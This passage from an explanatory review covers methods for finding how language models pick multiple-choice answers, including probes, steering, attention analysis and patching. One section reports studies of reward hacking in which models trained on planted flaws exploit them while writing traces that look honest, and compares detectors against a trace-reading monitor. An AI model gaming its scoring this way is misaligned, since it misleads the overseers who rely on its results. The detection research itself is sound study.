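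A low probe score also doesn't prove that the model has no early answer. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B reached only 0.690, but the model gave the same answer without its reasoning in all 50 tested cases. The two figures come from different samples, since the ellipsis test used only correct responses. Still, a probe based on a simple difference of averages may miss an answer that the model can produce immediately.

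Even a strong probe shows only that information is present. A model's activations contain a great deal that has no bearing on its choice, so the team tested whether the answer depended on the direction that the probe had found. While the model wrote its response, they added a multiple of *w* to its activations at every token:

x′ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes toward yes and a negative one toward no. This technique, called steering, often reversed the answer. Any large disturbance might also reverse answers by disrupting the model's reasoning, so the team pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*. That reversed up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. Pushing along *w* reversed more answers in every combination, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

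Steered models often wrote reasons to fit the imposed answer. One judged a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible after writing that he is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that such falsehoods, chosen to fit the answer, show that the model can still reason but is defending a fixed conclusion. Their data give this limited support. A judge model classified a random sample of 200 reversed answers, and only 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, as in the Messi example. Another 108 had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, and 40 had true premises and a conclusion that did not follow. On a second pass, the judge changed its label in nearly a fifth of the cases.

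Another weakness is that the push also covered the tokens that state the final answer. Some reversals may therefore come from making "yes" more likely as the last word, without changing an earlier decision. Stopping the push just before the answer would settle this, but the team leaves that experiment to future work.

The steering result did not carry over to GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested. The answer could still be decoded, with the probe exceeding 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering reversed hardly any more answers than the random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, though the steering method may also have been too weak.

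Evidence from tool use suggests that some reasoning models do respond to such a push. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, with an AUC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC dipped early in the trace and recovered by the end. The early and late predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, steering led Qwen3-4B to answer a request to play a song by setting the volume to 100, because a volume control was its only tool. However, whether to call a tool is a choice between two actions, so these results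 don't show how a model chooses among four answers.

### Using truncation to detect shortcuts

If an answer is available unusually early, the model may have taken a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this idea to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts a trace at several percentages of its length, forces answers at each cut and records their average reward. TRACE's score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the trace kept. A model that earns a reward of 0.9 at every cut scores 0.9, while one that earns nothing until the last few sentences scores close to 0.

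The team trained Qwen2.5 and other models on tasks with planted flaws. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number as correct. In the coding tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the scoring program gave full marks to any code containing "else".

They needed to know which responses relied on a flaw. For the disguised answers, they swapped in a wrong number and checked whether the model now failed. For the faulty scoring programs, they scored the response again with a sound program. They used the model's average score before this training as the threshold for calling a response a hack.

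Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a monitor, a language model that read the full trace and looked for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When Qwen2.5-3B answered mathematics problems with and without the disguised answer, TRACE came close to 1.0 and the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. TRACE still rose above 0.8 in a harder test where only a quarter of the training problems contained the disguised answer. Across their settings, Wang and colleagues report gains of over 65% in mathematics against a 72-billion-parameter monitor and over 30% in coding against a 32-billion-parameter one.

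In one example, a model was asked how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form. Its solution looked like honest work, with a wrong intermediate result and a correction. Only cutting the trace short and forcing an early answer revealed that the model was already giving the planted number.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't transfer easily to multiple-choice items. TRACE rests on the assumption that a model needs written reasoning to solve an item honestly. When a model can solve an item without writing anything, its early answer comes from knowledge and the long trace justifies that answer afterward. Wang and colleagues observed that models relied less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and word puzzles. They suspect, but did not test, that the models were guessing from the candidate answers.

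On an ordinary benchmark, then, a high early score can come from knowing the answer, remembering the item or spotting a conspicuous option. Their check with a wrong number transfers to the new format better than the score does. If a planted hint moves to a different option and the model's answer follows it, the hint influenced the answer, however early that answer appeared.

### What the options had already contributed

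The model has already processed every option by the first token of its reasoning, so an answer recovered there by a probe or a forced letter may come from the stem alone, from a cue in the wording, or from a thorough comparison of all four options inside the network. Early decodability shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer, but not that it ignored the options. R1, for example, may have compared the four definitions of "New World Order" before it started writing.

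The missing control is a probe on the hidden states after the stem but before the first option. Because of causal masking, these states cannot depend on the options. If the probe could predict the model's eventual choice, the model would have had something close to its answer before it processed the options.

This probe has to predict the content of the answer rather than its letter, because nothing determines whether "arid and parched" will be A or C until the options appear. On shuffled items, a letter probe should therefore do no better than chance. Predicting content is easy for yes-or-no questions such as those of Cox and colleagues, where the same two answers recur. For ordinary items, a researcher could train the probe to score how well the state at the end of the stem fits each option, with the options encoded separately, and check whether the model later picks the best-fitting option.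 Two baselines would be essential. One is the same matching with text representations from an unrelated model, because a correct option often shares its topic with the stem. The other is a prediction from the options alone, because a cue in them may be enough to predict the choice.

Neither Boppana and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues report this control, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run it. Boppana and colleagues came closest by plotting the probe's accuracy over the whole sequence, including the prompt. They found that accuracy was above chance while R1 was still processing the question, but they did not separate the stem from the options. Because their probe predicted letters, any success before the first option would more likely come from memorized items or an uneven answer key than from an answer worked out from the stem.

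A failure of the stem probe would be harder to interpret than a success. The model might need the options to find its answer, it might not work out an answer until the prompt asks for one, or the probe might be too weak, as the linear probe was on R1. Running the same kind of probe after the last option would help test the third possibility, because a probe that works there can at least detect an answer.

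## Attention to the options and causal tests inside the model

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain an answer, but not which option's text the answer came from. In a transformer, information passes between tokens only through attention, so an obvious next step is to measure how much the model attends to each option when it answers. This is simple to measure, but the results are easy to misread. Researchers get stronger evidence by interfering with the network, for example by blocking its access to one option and checking whether the answer changes.

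### Queries, keys and attention weights

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, units that work in parallel and move information between tokens. From the hidden state at every token, a head computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query at position m with the keys at m and all earlier positions. If d is the length of the query, the weight that position m gives to position n is

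aₘₙ = exp(qₘ·kₙ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₘ·kⱼ/√d).

The weights add up to 1. The head's output at m is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

As an invented example, suppose an attention head's query at the answer position is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d = 4. The head can attend to only three tokens, the last ones in options A, B and C of the desert item.

| Token | Key | q·k | q·k/√d | Weight | Size of the value | Weight × size |
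|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| End of B | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| End of C | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Option C gets two-thirds of the attention, but A contributes more to the output because A's value is four times as large. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues therefore used the product in the last column, which they call value-weighted attention, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023).

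### Why a total for each option misleads

The simplest measure starts from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its letter. The evaluator adds up that token's attention weights over the words of each option. (These are the model's own weights, unlike those in the pooling probe of Boppana and colleagues.)

Longer options collect more attention weight. A head that spread its attention evenly over words would give "dry and covered in grass" five-thirds as much as "arid and parched", regardless of meaning. Dividing by length removes this advantage but dilutes the signal from a head that attends to only one token of an option. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) got poor results from averaging over all the tokens of an option. They got the best results from the full stop and the end-of-line token after the option.

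An option's position also affects how much attention it receives. In most models, the comparison of query and key depends partly on the distance between tokens, so a head may attend more to the last option because it is nearest to the query token. Averaging over rotations of the option order reduces this problem.

Large models also have thousands of heads. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Lieberum and colleagues studied, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in all. An average over all of them could easily hide the few that select an option.

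The hardest problem to correct is that information moves between tokens before the answer position attends to them. By the end of option D, the hidden state may already contain a summary of all four options. If the answer position gets its information about A from the last token of D, that attention counts toward D's total.

### Single heads that find the right option

Tulchinskii and colleagues avoided totals and looked for individual heads that select an option. For each head, they took the query at the last prompt token, N, and the key at tᵢ, the end-of-line token after option i. The query-key score, or QK-score, is

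S(i) = q_N · k_tᵢ,

and the option with the highest score counts as the head's choice. In the invented example, the scores are 2, 0 and 4, so the head chooses C.

The researchers compute the QK-score before the model applies its positional encoding, which adjusts queries and keys according to their tokens' positions. The score therefore differs from the quantity the model uses, and the highest-scoring token isn't always the one that receives the most attention. The difference was small in Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary attention weights at the same tokens gave accuracies within a point of the QK-score's on three of four benchmarks and about 4 points lower on HellaSwag.

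For each benchmark, the researchers tested every attention head on 5% of the items and evaluated the best one on the rest. They covered 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the models answered without written reasoning. Every item had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. HaluDialogue, in the table below, asks for the most suitable reply in a conversation.

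| Model | Benchmark | Model's own output | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HellaSwag | 33.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HellaSwag | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | HellaSwag | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HaluDialogue | 18.9% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% |

The largest gain on HellaSwag is 27.4 points, for Llama 3 8B. So a model can encode the right option internally and still output another letter. The best attention heads are in the middle layers, and Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that later layers sometimes override them. A wrong letter is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to process the options.

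The head has an advantage because the researchers used correct answers to choose it. But choosing one head from a fixed set (1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B) leaves far less room for learning new patterns than training a probe does.

Much of the gap seems to come from letter preferences and an unfamiliar format. On HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% from its output and 63.4% from its best head. PriDe, the correction for letter preferences, raised the output score to 63.0%, so the output probabilities contained nearly as much information about the right option as the head did. Five solved examples in the prompt raised the output score similarly, to 63.6%. But on MMLU, PriDe lowered Llama 2 7B's output score from 26.7% to 15.5%, while the best head scored 33.6%.

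Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads, which they call select-and-copy heads, by setting the heads' outputs to zero. When they zeroed every head that chose options better than chance, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell close to chance. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random heads. In the instruction-tuned version and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy still fell substantially, but in some cases no more than it did with random heads. The causal evidence is therefore good for the base model but weaker for models closer to the ones people use.

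The heads' contribution is less clear. On a task that only required matching a given word to one of the options, the 20 best heads of Llama 3.1 8B scored between 99.5% and 100%. This fits a model that answers from the stem and then finds the matching option, with its answer in the query and the options in the keys. But the query can also draw on all four options, so it may already contain the result of comparing them.

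### From the option's text to its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to pick the right text and produce the matching letter. Lieberum and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on MMLU. It scored 26% when they compared its probabilities for the letters and 32% when they compared its probabilities for the texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with letters and 65% with texts. The smaller model seemed able to identify some correct texts without being able to produce their letters.

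In the larger model, 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's score, measured on six MMLU subjects on which the model did well. The most interesting are the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and raise its score. Some other heads mostly attend to one fixed letter or spread their attention evenly over all four.

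None of these output heads attended mainly to the text of the options. Lieberum and colleagues traced the input of the correct letter heads to earlier "content gatherer" heads, which move information from the text of the right option to the final token. An evaluator who examined only the output heads might therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignored the options' text. Causal masking makes both steps necessary, because the letter C comes before "arid and parched" and its hidden state can't contain information from those words.

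Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, located the layer at which the choice reaches the final token. They used activation patching, which inserts hidden states from one run of a model into another. On the desert item, their procedure would work as follows:

1. Run the model on the item with "arid and parched" at C, and check that it answers C.
2. Move that text to B, check that the model now answers B, and save the hidden state of the final token at every layer.
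3. Run the first version again, but replace the final token's state at one layer with the saved state.
4. Repeat this for each layer and record which letter comes out.

If patching the state at one layer changes the model's answer from C to B, the state at that layer already determines the letter. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, this happened at layer 24, where a single attention head was responsible for the effect. Later layers raised the probability of the chosen letter. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the model gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. These tests identify a layer where the model seems to settle on a letter, but they don't explain how it judged the options.

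Llama 3 models can match the options to the question after reading both. When the options come first, causal masking prevents a model from using the question to judge each option as it reads it. An informal experiment compared this order with the question-first order in three combinations of Llama 3 model and task where accuracy was at least 90% in both. Nearly the same heads had the largest direct effect on the answer in both orders. Those heads might receive different information in each order, so the overlap doesn't prove that the whole process is the same.

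*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* examined heads that copy labels in models that answer questions about images. For each set of labels, the researchers measured the gap between the two labels with the most attention. Sets with larger gaps had higher accuracy. On one benchmark, lowercase letters had a gap of 0.651 and an accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 0.499 and 74.3% for Roman numerals. The correlation between gap and accuracy was 0.93 on both benchmarks, but one had only four sets of labels and the other five. With four points, a correlation of 0.93 gives p = 0.07. Because the researchers measured attention to labels, the results give little evidence about how the models used the text of the options.

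### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two 2019 papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer, an older design than the transformer. They reasoned that if the weights explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

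Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.4 on movie reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste", but other attention weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. They objected that the network had learned to compute its attention weights jointly with the rest of the model, while Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text. Finding a second set of weights that works doesn't show that the first set played no role. In their view, attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations are possible.

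They also trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. These weights could not differ from the ordinary ones as much as before, and they were usually less useful. When a simpler model used them to decide which words mattered in diabetes records, its F1 score was 0.50, compared with 0.75 for ordinary weights. On anemia records, the two kinds of weights did equally well.

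*Attention is not not Explanation* suggests first checking whether a task needs attention at all. On news articles, a network scored 0.960 when forced to weight all words equally, almost the same as its 0.964 with learned weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends using saliency methods instead of attention to find the words that mattered. These methods estimate each input token's effect on the output. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, says the debate over whether attention explains a model's output is unlikely to end soon.

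Attention to an option is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for that option to affect the answer to a multiple-choice item. The answer position can give A's tokens no weight and still receive information about A from D's tokens. When it does attend to an option, the value vector may be tiny or may raise the scores of all four letters equally. Later layers can also override the option a head selects, as seems to happen in the models whose best head is more accurate than their own output.

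Tulchinskii and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried to find good heads without using the answer key. They ranked heads by how much attention each gave to the options and how often the option it selected changed from item to item. Some of the best heads ranked near the top, but so did some inaccurate ones.

### Attention during long reasoning

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how attention to the options changes over a long reasoning trace, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest result, in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025), is about images. Researchers used steering to lengthen the reasoning of a model that reads images. Attention to the image fell, and attention to the instruction rose, especially toward its end. They conclude that longer reasoning makes the model rely more on language than on the image.

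A similar study of options would need to correct for the growing length of the text. If 40 of the 100 tokens in a prompt belong to the options, attention spread evenly across the prompt gives them 40% of the weight. After a trace of 3,900 tokens, an even spread gives them only 1%, so a fall in attention doesn't by itself mean that the model is neglecting the options. The model may also have restated the options in its trace and be attending to those copies instead.

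### Blocking and patching an option

Causal tests change what the model can access and then measure the effect on its answer. To block an option, the evaluator sets the attention weights on its tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the invented example, blocking C raises the weight on A from 0.245 to 0.73. The answer could change because of this extra weight on A rather than the loss of C, so the test needs a control that blocks the same number of unimportant tokens.

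The result also depends on which positions are blocked from attending to an option. If the evaluator blocks only the answer position from attending to C, information about C can still reach it through D or the text after the options. Blocking every later token from attending to C prevents this. If the answer changes only under the wider block, the information probably travelled through other tokens.

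Patching replaces an option's content instead of removing it. The evaluator runs a second version of the desert item with "lush and tropical" and "arid and parched" swapped, saves the hidden states at those texts, and inserts them into the original run. The two texts must have the same number of tokens for the states to line up.

Both tests are most useful when they affect only part of the network. Replacing the states of both texts at every layer amounts to giving the model the second prompt, and blocking an option from all later tokens is much like blanking its text. The evaluator could learn about as much with less work by editing the item. But an edit can't hide C from the answer position while leaving it visible to the tokens of D, or replace only the states at the end-of-line tokens to test whether the content has collected there.

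Interventions can mislead too. Lieberum and colleagues warn that later components may compensate for a change, so an option or a head that normally matters can appear to have no effect. Setting a head's output to zero can also put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Their experiments instead used activations from another prompt of the same kind.

### What each process predicts for the desert item

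Suppose a model answers the desert item with C and the evaluator wants to know how it chose that answer. In the first three tests below, the evaluator blocks the named text from every later token but leaves the option letters visible. In the last test, the evaluator uses patching to swap the texts of B and C. The entries are predictions, not measurements.

| Process | Block the stem | Block the text of C | Block the text of A | Exchange B and C |
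|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by letter or position | C | C | C | C |
| Choosing from a cue (only C pairs synonyms) | C | Another letter | C | B |
| Answering "very dry" from the stem, then matching | No clear choice | A, the nearest match | C | B |
| Eliminating the wrong options | Rejects only D | C, the one left over | C or A | B |

Exchanging options B and C detects a preference for the letter or position, because only a model with that preference still chooses C. Blocking access to the stem distinguishes the use of a cue from the two processes that need the question. This works only if both the options and the answer position lose access to the stem, because the options' hidden states would otherwise still carry information from it.

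Blocking the text of C is the most informative way to distinguish matching from elimination. A model that matches can no longer use the text of C, so it should switch to A, which contains "dry". A model that eliminates can still reject A, B and D, so it should keep choosing C even without access to its text. A model biased toward the letter C would also keep choosing it, so this result is evidence of elimination only if the model chose B after the exchange.

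A move away from C is harder to interpret. The model may avoid an option that it can't read, as some models avoid "none of the above". A model that works backward and stops at the first option that fits would also move away from C, even though it checked the options against the stem.

The evaluator should record the probabilities of all four letters, because the chosen letter can stay the same while the probabilities change. If blocking attention to the text of A raises A's probability from 0.05 to 0.35 while C remains the most likely answer, the text of A had been lowering A's probability, as elimination predicts. A model that only matched "very dry" to C would not be expected to change so much.

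A further test could check whether the model compares the options with each other. The evaluator would stop the tokens of each option from attending to the other options, while the answer position could still attend to all four. If the answer changed, the model probably relied on comparisons it made while reading the list. If the answer stayed the same, the model could still have compared the options at the answer position, where more attention to one option leaves less for the others.

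Written reasoning makes all these tests harder. If a trace has already quoted "arid and parched", the model can still use that copy when the original text is blocked, and a paraphrase such as "the dry one" carries much of the same information. The evaluator would have to block the option before the reasoning starts and let the model write a new trace. The new trace may differ from the original in other ways, so the comparison needs many traces with and without the block.

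## Checking the tests against known cases and combining them

All the tests so far infer a process from behaviour. If a model keeps answering C after the options move, for example, the evaluator concludes that it prefers C. The evaluator can't check that conclusion for an ordinary benchmark answer, because nobody knows how the model reached it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes the same difficulty with methods that highlight the words a text classifier relied on, because testers usually don't know in advance which shortcut the classifier learned. One remedy is to build cases in which the evaluator knows the process, run the test on them and count its mistakes.

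### Building the cases

A preference for one answer position is the easiest process to build into a model. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on items whose correct answer is always at C until it answers C to nearly everything. Instructing a model to answer C is quicker, but the evaluator has to confirm that it complies.

To plant a cue, the evaluator could add the word "typically" to every correct option in the training items, then move it to a distractor in the test items. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) pairs training and test sets in this way on artificial tasks. In training, the intended rule and the shortcut give the same answer, so high accuracy shows only that the model can learn the data. In the test they give different answers, so how often the model picks the shortcut's answer helps to show which rule it learned. The model must be able to learn the intended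 rule from what it sees, and an item's content must not reveal whether the cue is present. If "typically" appeared only in biology items, the model might respond to the topic instead.

In the hidden-options test with a matching script, as in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, the model never sees the options, so it has to answer from the stem alone. To test methods that need the options in the prompt, an evaluator could fine-tune a model on transcripts in which the reasoning finishes before the options appear. But the evaluator would then have to check that the model still reasons without using the options when it sees them from the start.

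Elimination needs items that allow no other route:

> The capital of Veldor is not Arin, Melby or Tosk. What is the capital of Veldor?
>
> A. Arin
> B. Tosk
> C. Quenne
> D. Melby

The stem never mentions Quenne, and a second version that rules out three different names would expose a model that simply favours "Quenne". A model that is right on both versions in every order must have used the excluded names. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions recent work on tasks of this type, where the output reveals which intermediate steps must have taken place, and collections of traces that experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Those labels are weaker evidence if the experts could judge only from the text.

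*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds known cases for written explanations by editing a model's stored facts. Two versions of a model answer no to the same question, one because it was edited to have Berlin as the capital of France and the other because it was edited to have London. Each version's explanation is faithful only to that version, so a sound measure of faithfulness should match each explanation to the right version.

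### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of known shortcut answers that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of known honest answers it flags. If a test flags 160 of 200 shortcut answers and 20 of 200 honest ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The evaluator should choose the threshold for flagging on one set of known cases and measure both rates on another, because the test will look more accurate than it is on the cases used to choose the threshold.

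Examples of honest answering need to be chosen as carefully as examples of shortcuts. For TRACE, the forced-answer method for detecting reward hacking, Wang and colleagues trained one model with a planted flaw and one without it, then gave both models prompts that contained the flaw. If only the dishonest model had seen such prompts, a detector could have scored well just by recognizing the prompts. In Cacioli's study, Qwen-2.5-7B served as a similar control because it ignored the instruction to do badly and kept spreading its answers evenly over the positions. One such model is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, which Cacioli calls unknown because other unusual prompts might also make a model favour a few positions.

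Without a planted flaw, researchers have to label the answers afterwards, so the rates are only as accurate as the labels. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors on mathematics, code and AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. One was a language model that reads the trace, and another was TRACE. The third, the paper's own method, GRIFT, computes how training on each response would change the model's weights and uses this to sort the responses into two clusters. A strong language model then inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster is dishonest.

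On mathematics and code, swapping in a wrong hint identified the hacks, as in the TRACE experiments. AR-LSAT has no planted hint, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the correct solution. GRIFT reached an F1 of about 80% there, TRACE about 60% and the trace reader about 40%. But these scores measure agreement with GPT-5's reading of the trace. An answer may count as a hack if the model reasons honestly, makes a mistake and still picks the right letter, while a guess counts as honest if the model then writes sound reasoning for it.

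F1 also depends on how common hacks are. If their share is p, flagging every response gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). TRACE's F1 of 60% is therefore better than flagging everything only if hacks make up less than about 43% of the responses. The share of hacks can also affect the detector itself. GRIFT's F1 on mathematics dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its clustering tends to form groups of similar size.

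Balepur and colleagues validated BenchMarker, the toolkit that compares guessed questions with real ones, on 271 items, of which people labelled about 37% as flawed. Together with GPT-5's accuracy of 82% and F1 of 0.75, this implies a detection rate of about 73% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%. The human labels record only whether the guessed question matches the real one, so these rates measure how well GPT-5 compares questions, not how often a model took a shortcut. For each benchmark and flaw, the sample included up to ten items that GPT-5 had flagged and up to ten that it hadn't. On a whole benchmark, unflagged items usually far outnumber flagged ones, so the flawed items GPT-5 missed would make up a larger share of all flawed items, and the detection rate would probably be lower.

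Even with perfect labels, a detection rate from built cases is probably optimistic. A model trained to follow "typically" on every item is easier to detect than a natural case, such as a model that slightly favors longer options. Planting cues of several strengths would show how quickly the detection rate falls as cues weaken.

### Response times and eye movements in people

Exam researchers have the same problem with students, but they can collect data while the student works. Computer-based tests log the time spent on each item. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong used such logs from low-stakes tests without time pressure. They counted an answer as a rapid guess if it came faster than a threshold for that item, too fast for the student to have read and considered it. Their measure, response time effort, is the share of items on which the student took at least that long:

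RTE = (items answered at or above the threshold) / (all items).

A student who rushes through 15 of 60 items has an RTE of 0.75. Earlier researchers had found rapid guessing near the end of timed, high-stakes tests, when students were running out of time. Wise and Kong found it throughout the test they studied and took it as a sign of low motivation. Rapid guesses are right about as often as random answers, which supports this reading. *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) introduced a scoring model that uses response times to estimate student ability and item properties.

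The length of a language model's reasoning trace is not equivalent to a student's response time. A student who answers in one second can't have read four options, but a model has processed all of them before it outputs even a single letter. A long trace isn't a good sign of effort either. In the TRACE experiments, trace length changed similarly during training for the model that exploited the planted flaw and the one that didn't.

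The accuracy check does carry over. If very short traces are guesses, their answers should be right about 25% of the time on four-option items. If they are right 90% of the time, the short traces more likely belong to easy items.

Tsai and colleagues (2012), in *Visual attention for solving multiple-choice science problem*, tracked the eye movements of six university students as they predicted landslides from four images, each showing a different combination of four factors. The students also thought aloud. They generally looked longer at the image they chose than at those they rejected, and longer at relevant factors than at irrelevant ones. With only six students and one problem, the study is weak evidence for a general claim.

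Lindner, Eitel and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Decision Making Process in Multiple-Choice Assessment*, tracked where 14 psychology students and 12 students of economics or law looked as they answered 21 ordinary text questions about the brain, each with four options. After the test, the students marked which options they could not rule out. The table gives the average time they spent looking at each kind of option.

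| Students | Ruled out | Not ruled out, but not chosen | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.98 s | 1.75 s | 2.18 s |
| Economics or law | 1.38 s | 1.99 s | 3.07 s |

The psychology students scored 15.2 out of 21 on average and the others 9.5, yet both groups looked longest at the options they chose. Among the psychology students, the share of time spent on correct options correlated strongly with the test score (r = 0.85). Some correlation almost has to occur, since students look longest at what they choose and better students choose correct options more often. But when they answered wrongly, the psychology students also spent a larger share of their time on the correct option than the others did (23% against 19%), which suggests partial knowledge that the score doesn't measure.

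Lindner and colleagues also divided the time spent on each solution into ten equal intervals. Over the last three, time spent looking at the chosen option rose while time on the others stayed level or fell. They suggest that the student may have decided without yet being aware of it, or may have decided consciously and then looked the choice over again. So even a direct record of gaze doesn't show whether the late looks helped the student decide. Similarly, a paragraph in favour of C near the end of a reasoning trace may have contributed to the choice or come after it.

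Attention weights differ from gaze, although researchers describe both as attention. A reader has to look at an option to read it, while a transformer can pick up the content of option A from the tokens of option D. The eye-tracking study's design is more useful for research on models. Lindner and colleagues kept correct options and distractors similar in length and in how common their words were, so a long look was unlikely to reflect extra reading time. They also asked which distractors had seemed plausible, instead of treating all wrong options alike. An evaluator can similarly distinguish between wrong options by using the probability a model gives each one.

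### Which processes each test can separate

Suppose a model correctly chose C on an ordinary item, and the evaluator wants to know how it reached that answer. The table gives the expected result of each test for each of the four processes. Within a row, cells with the same symbol have the same expected result, and a cell without a symbol has a different expected result from every other cell.

| Test | Letter or position | Cue in the options | Stem, then match | Working backward or eliminating |
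|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question hidden | Still C † | Still C † | No clear choice ‡ | No clear choice ‡ |
| Options hidden | Free answer unrelated to the text of C † | Free answer unrelated to the text of C † | Free answer means the same as C | Free answer matches C only if the stem is enough |
| Options reordered | Stays with the letter C | Follows the text † | Follows the text † | Follows the text † |
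| Correct option replaced by "none of the above" | C † | Another letter | C, unless a distractor comes close † | C † |
| Early forced answer | C at once † | C at once † | C once the model has its answer ‡ | C once it has checked the options ‡ |
| Text of option C blocked | C † | Another letter ‡ | Another letter, the nearest match ‡ | C, as the one left over † |

No row separates all four processes. Reordering isolates a preference for a letter or position but doesn't distinguish the other three. Adding the hidden-question test identifies cue use, because only a model that relies on cues chooses the same option text both when the options are reordered and when the question is hidden. The contrast set also tests for cue use, but with the question visible.

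Matching and eliminating remain the hardest pair to tell apart. The hidden-options test helps when the stem isn't enough to produce an answer, as in the Veldor item. Otherwise the evaluator needs to block the text of an option, which requires access to the model's internals.

In the replacement test, a model that always answers C gets the edited item right whenever "none of the above" replaces a correct answer at C. Moving that option to another letter fixes this problem, because the model still answers C and gets the item wrong.

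Predictions for early forced answers are the least certain, because an answer the model knew or worked out before writing would look the same as one chosen from a cue or a letter preference. A model can also mix processes, so the table is most useful for ruling out explanations.

### An audit of 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator audits an open model on a benchmark of 1,000 four-option items. Each call in the table is one request to the model.

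| Step | Items | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three more runs of the same prompt | 200 | 600 |
| The other three rotations of the options | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Question hidden, in all four rotations | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Options hidden, then matched in a second call | 600 | 1,200 |
| Correct option or a distractor replaced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forced answers at five cuts | 200 | 1,000 |
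| Text of each option blocked, with a control for each | 100 | 800 |

The total is 12,600 calls, or 12.6 times as many as an ordinary run. The cost depends more on the length of the outputs than on the number of calls, because forcing the model to answer with a single letter adds little to the cost of the prompt, while a full reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens.

The repeats and rotations come first because the evaluator needs to know the effects of noise and order to interpret the later tests. The hidden-question test follows because it needs no new writing. Only 600 items go into the hidden-options test, on the assumption that the other 400 stems make no sense without their options. Replacing options comes later because people should check that each edited item still has one right answer. The last two steps use samples. If the evaluator draws them from items that earlier tests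 left unresolved, the results describe only those items.

Every comparison should pair the same items across two conditions. Say accuracy falls from 60% in the original order to 56% in a rotation. If b items change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, McNemar's test for paired results uses

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance. With b = 70 and c = 30, z is 4.0, which is strong evidence of a real fall. With b = 270 and c = 230, the net loss is still 40 items but z is only 1.8, and the more interesting result is that half the items changed.

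The comparison has to include items that the model first got wrong. If an evaluator retests only the items the model got right, some answers will become wrong through noise alone, and no wrong answers can become right to offset them. The repeated runs show how large this effect is.

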